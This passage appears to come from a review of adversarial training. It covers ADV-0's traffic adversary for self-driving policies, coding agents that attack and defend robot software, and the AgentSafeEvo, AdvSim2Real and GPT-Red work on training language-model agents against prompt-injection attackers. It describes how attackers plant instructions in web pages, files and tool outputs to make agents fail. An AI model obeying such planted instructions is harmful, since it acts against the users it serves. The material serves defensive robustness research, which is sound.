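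Suppose the other car stays in its lane 99% of the time, cuts in about 1% of the time, and swerves straight at the protagonist once in a million times. The protagonist's return is 50 if the car stays in its lane, 40 if it cuts in, and 35 if it swerves. With τ = 2, the adversary stays in its lane in 40% of episodes, cuts in during 60%, and swerves in fewer than one in 1,000. The cut-in becomes common because it is both harmful and reasonably likely, while the swerve does the most harm but is so unlikely to begin with that it stays rare.

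The generator proposes 32 paths, and ADV-0 quickly estimates the protagonist's return against each one by comparing it with the protagonist's recent paths through the same scene, without running the simulator. ADV-0 then draws a path with probability proportional to exp(−Ĵ/τ), where Ĵ is the estimated return. With τ = 0.1, the value that worked best, a path with an estimated return one point lower than another's is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn. ADV-0 therefore nearly always picks one of the most harmful candidates, and realism depends on what the generator proposes.

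ADV-0 also trains the generator, by pairing candidate paths and making it more likely to produce whichever one leaves the protagonist with the lower return. A penalty limits how far the generator moves from its original traffic model. The resulting attacks were somewhat less realistic than random draws from the traffic model, scoring 11.4 compared with 9.8 on a measure where lower is better.

The ADV-0 paper also proves a lower bound on the return in real traffic, provided that real traffic stays close enough to the traffic model. The bound subtracts

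$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\, V_{\max} \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

from the return against the adversary. V_max is the largest possible value of a state, and D_KL measures how far the generator has moved from the traffic model. With γ = 0.99, the subtracted amount exceeds V_max unless D_KL is below about 0.00005. The theorem explains why it helps to keep the adversary realistic, but it does not provide a useful safety guarantee.

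#### Crashes and rare events

The comparison covered six RL algorithms, with five training runs each. The baselines trained on recorded traffic alone, against a heuristic adversary, or with closed-loop adversarial training, an earlier method whose adversary tries to cause collisions. None of them trained with random disturbances. The table shows how often the trained policies crashed in 100 unfamiliar scenes.

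| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0's adversary | Average over five kinds of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% | 32.0% |
| Heuristic adversary | 20.1% | 33.1% | 28.7% |
| Closed-loop adversarial training | 18.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0, generator not updated | 16.7% | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 24.0% |

ADV-0 reduced crashes both under attack and in ordinary recorded traffic. Training with a generator that did not learn still gave most of the improvement over training on recorded traffic.

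Rewarding the adversary with the negative of the protagonist's full return worked better than rewarding it only for collisions, which raised the average crash rate from 24.0% to 27.0%. This may be because an adversary that aims only for collisions finds fewer of the other failures, such as leaving the road or getting stuck. The humanoid study instead added a reward for falls, but it did not compare this with a purely zero-sum adversary.

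The version closest to random training used τ = 5, which the paper likens to domain randomisation. Both this version and one that always chose the most harmful path did worse than τ = 0.1. But at τ = 5, a path on which the protagonist loses 10 more points is still seven times as likely to be drawn. The test therefore shows that a weaker preference for harmful paths was less effective, but it does not replace a comparison with random paths. The earlier TORCS driving study did include a group trained with random actions.

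The researchers also searched the Waymo recordings for rare, dangerous events that ADV-0 had not generated, such as moments less than 0.4 seconds from a collision. The next table shows results for these scenes when the surrounding cars could react to the protagonist.

| Training | Episodes with a near miss | Time when avoiding a collision required hard braking | Average shortest time to collision |
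|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 89.5% | 69.7% | 0.59 s |
| Heuristic adversary | 74.5% | 48.8% | 0.86 s |
| Closed-loop adversarial training | 83.0% | 44.8% | 0.83 s |
| ADV-0 | 63.5% | 33.7% | 0.99 s |

A near miss means coming within half a metre or one second of a collision without crashing. A policy could therefore reduce its near misses by crashing more often, and the paper does not give crash rates for these scenes. The need for hard braking also decreased, which makes this explanation less likely. When the other cars followed their recorded paths, ADV-0 again had the fewest near misses, although the heuristic adversary led to a slightly longer average time to collision.

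These were real events, but the protagonist drove through them in a simulator, and no real car used the policies.

Further training with ADV-0 also reduced the crash rates of two planners that had learned to drive by imitation, from 35.7% to 26.3% and from 39.6% to 30.5%. Both kept less closely to the target speed afterwards. The study compared each planner with itself before the extra training, so part of the gain may come from RL itself rather than the adversary.

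### Programs that attack and defend

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the two-player idea to software. Coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs, wrote attacks on a robot's software and defences against them. After each round, both sides saw the results and the opponent's tested code, then revised their programs. The language models did not change, so this is adversarial training only in a loose sense. Neither of the two case studies had a baseline with random disturbances, and each was a single run of eight rounds.

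In the first case study, a simulated car had to drive 60 metres along an empty road. Five attackers faced one shared defence in each round. The car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in 6.

In the second round, all five attacks stopped the car from finishing. Because different attacks had the same effect on the car, the defending agent added a backup driver that could control the car directly. The car then reached its goal in all five matches of the third round. In the fourth, one attacker exploited a rule that made the backup driver stand down, and the car crashed.

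The second case study used a simulated G1 humanoid, which had to walk three metres. It measured what share of the loss caused by an attack the defence restored:

$$\rho = \frac{q_{\text{both}} - q_{\text{attack}}}{q_{\text{clean}} - q_{\text{attack}}}$$

Here q is the quality of the walk, measured with both programs running, with only the attack running, and with neither running. If these values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the defence has restored half of the quality lost to the attack.

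When it was not attacked, the robot always reached its goal, with or without the defence. Of the 40 attacks, 30 stopped an undefended robot. With the defence running, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 trials against these 30 attacks.

The defended robot failed in 16 of 30 trials against the other ten attacks, none of which had stopped the undefended robot. The defence may have reacted badly to these attacks, but chance could also play a part, because Benaharon and colleagues tried each attack only once on the undefended robot.

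Some revisions solved a specific problem. After false tilt readings repeatedly made the robot fall, the defending agent lowered the largest tilt it would accept from 0.35 to 0.22 radians, and the robot succeeded in two of the next three trials. But later attackers stayed within similar limits. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that defences written as programs remain specific in this way once attackers adapt, much like KataGo's defences.

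### Language-model agents

A language-model agent can read web pages and email, run programs and use other tools on a user's behalf. Any text it reads may contain instructions planted by an attacker, which is known as prompt injection. Here, the state is everything the agent has read and done so far, and the disturbance is the content the adversary controls. A low-value state is one from which the agent is likely to do something unsafe or fail at the user's task.

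#### What each side earns

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that invents whole tasks, including the user's request, the tools and what the tools return. The defending agent receives +1 for acting safely or −1 for acting unsafely, and another +1 or −1 depending on whether it meets the user's legitimate request. Completing the legitimate part of a task safely therefore earns 2. Refusing the task entirely earns 0, as does completing it while also obeying the attacker.

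The agent attempts each task several times, and the attacker receives the negative of the agent's average reward. The familiar problem is that this rewards the attacker for creating hopeless situations. If the agent scores −2 on every attempt, the attacker receives the maximum reward, but the agent has no better attempt to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks on which the agent's scores vary.

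This weighting concentrates the agent's learning on tasks that it sometimes handles well. It changes only the size of the attacker's updates, so it does not reward the attacker for producing those tasks. If the attacker creates one task that the agent always fails and another that the agent handles half the time, the attacker still learns to produce the first kind more often.

*AgentSafeEvo* reports better robustness to attacks without a loss of general ability. The baselines include an agent trained against a fixed attacker, but none trained with random disturbances.

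*AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents in a simulated web and deals with hopeless tasks differently. Its attacker earns a reward only if its text makes the agent fail a task it had completed without the attack. The paper also describes an earlier method, ARLAS, in which the agent trains against all previous versions of its attacker.

#### Training at a larger scale

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker together with several defending models. The attacker earns a reward for causing a failure within set rules, such as changing only one web page or file. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task. These rewards are often not exact opposites, so the game is generally not zero-sum.

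One experiment trained some defenders against an attacker that learned alongside them and others against two kinds of fixed attacker. On tests not used in training, the defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This supports continuing to train the attacker, but the experiment had no comparison group trained with random disturbances.

The attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks when it trained against a single defender. Training it against several defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied. Vinitsky and colleagues had found a similar benefit in robotics when they trained one protagonist against several adversaries.

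OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate training data for GPT-5.6. This model did not train jointly with the attacker, so its results show the value of the attacks more than that of joint training. *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports that GPT-5.6 failed against 0.05% of the attacker's direct prompt injections and that its general abilities did not suffer.

GPT-5.6 did less well on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues held back the strongest attacks, several datasets and all coding tasks from training. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, but never more than 89%. Some of the failures may be grading errors. Much of the evidence for its progress comes from comparisons with older models, which also differ from it in other ways, so the effect of the adversarial training alone is uncertain.
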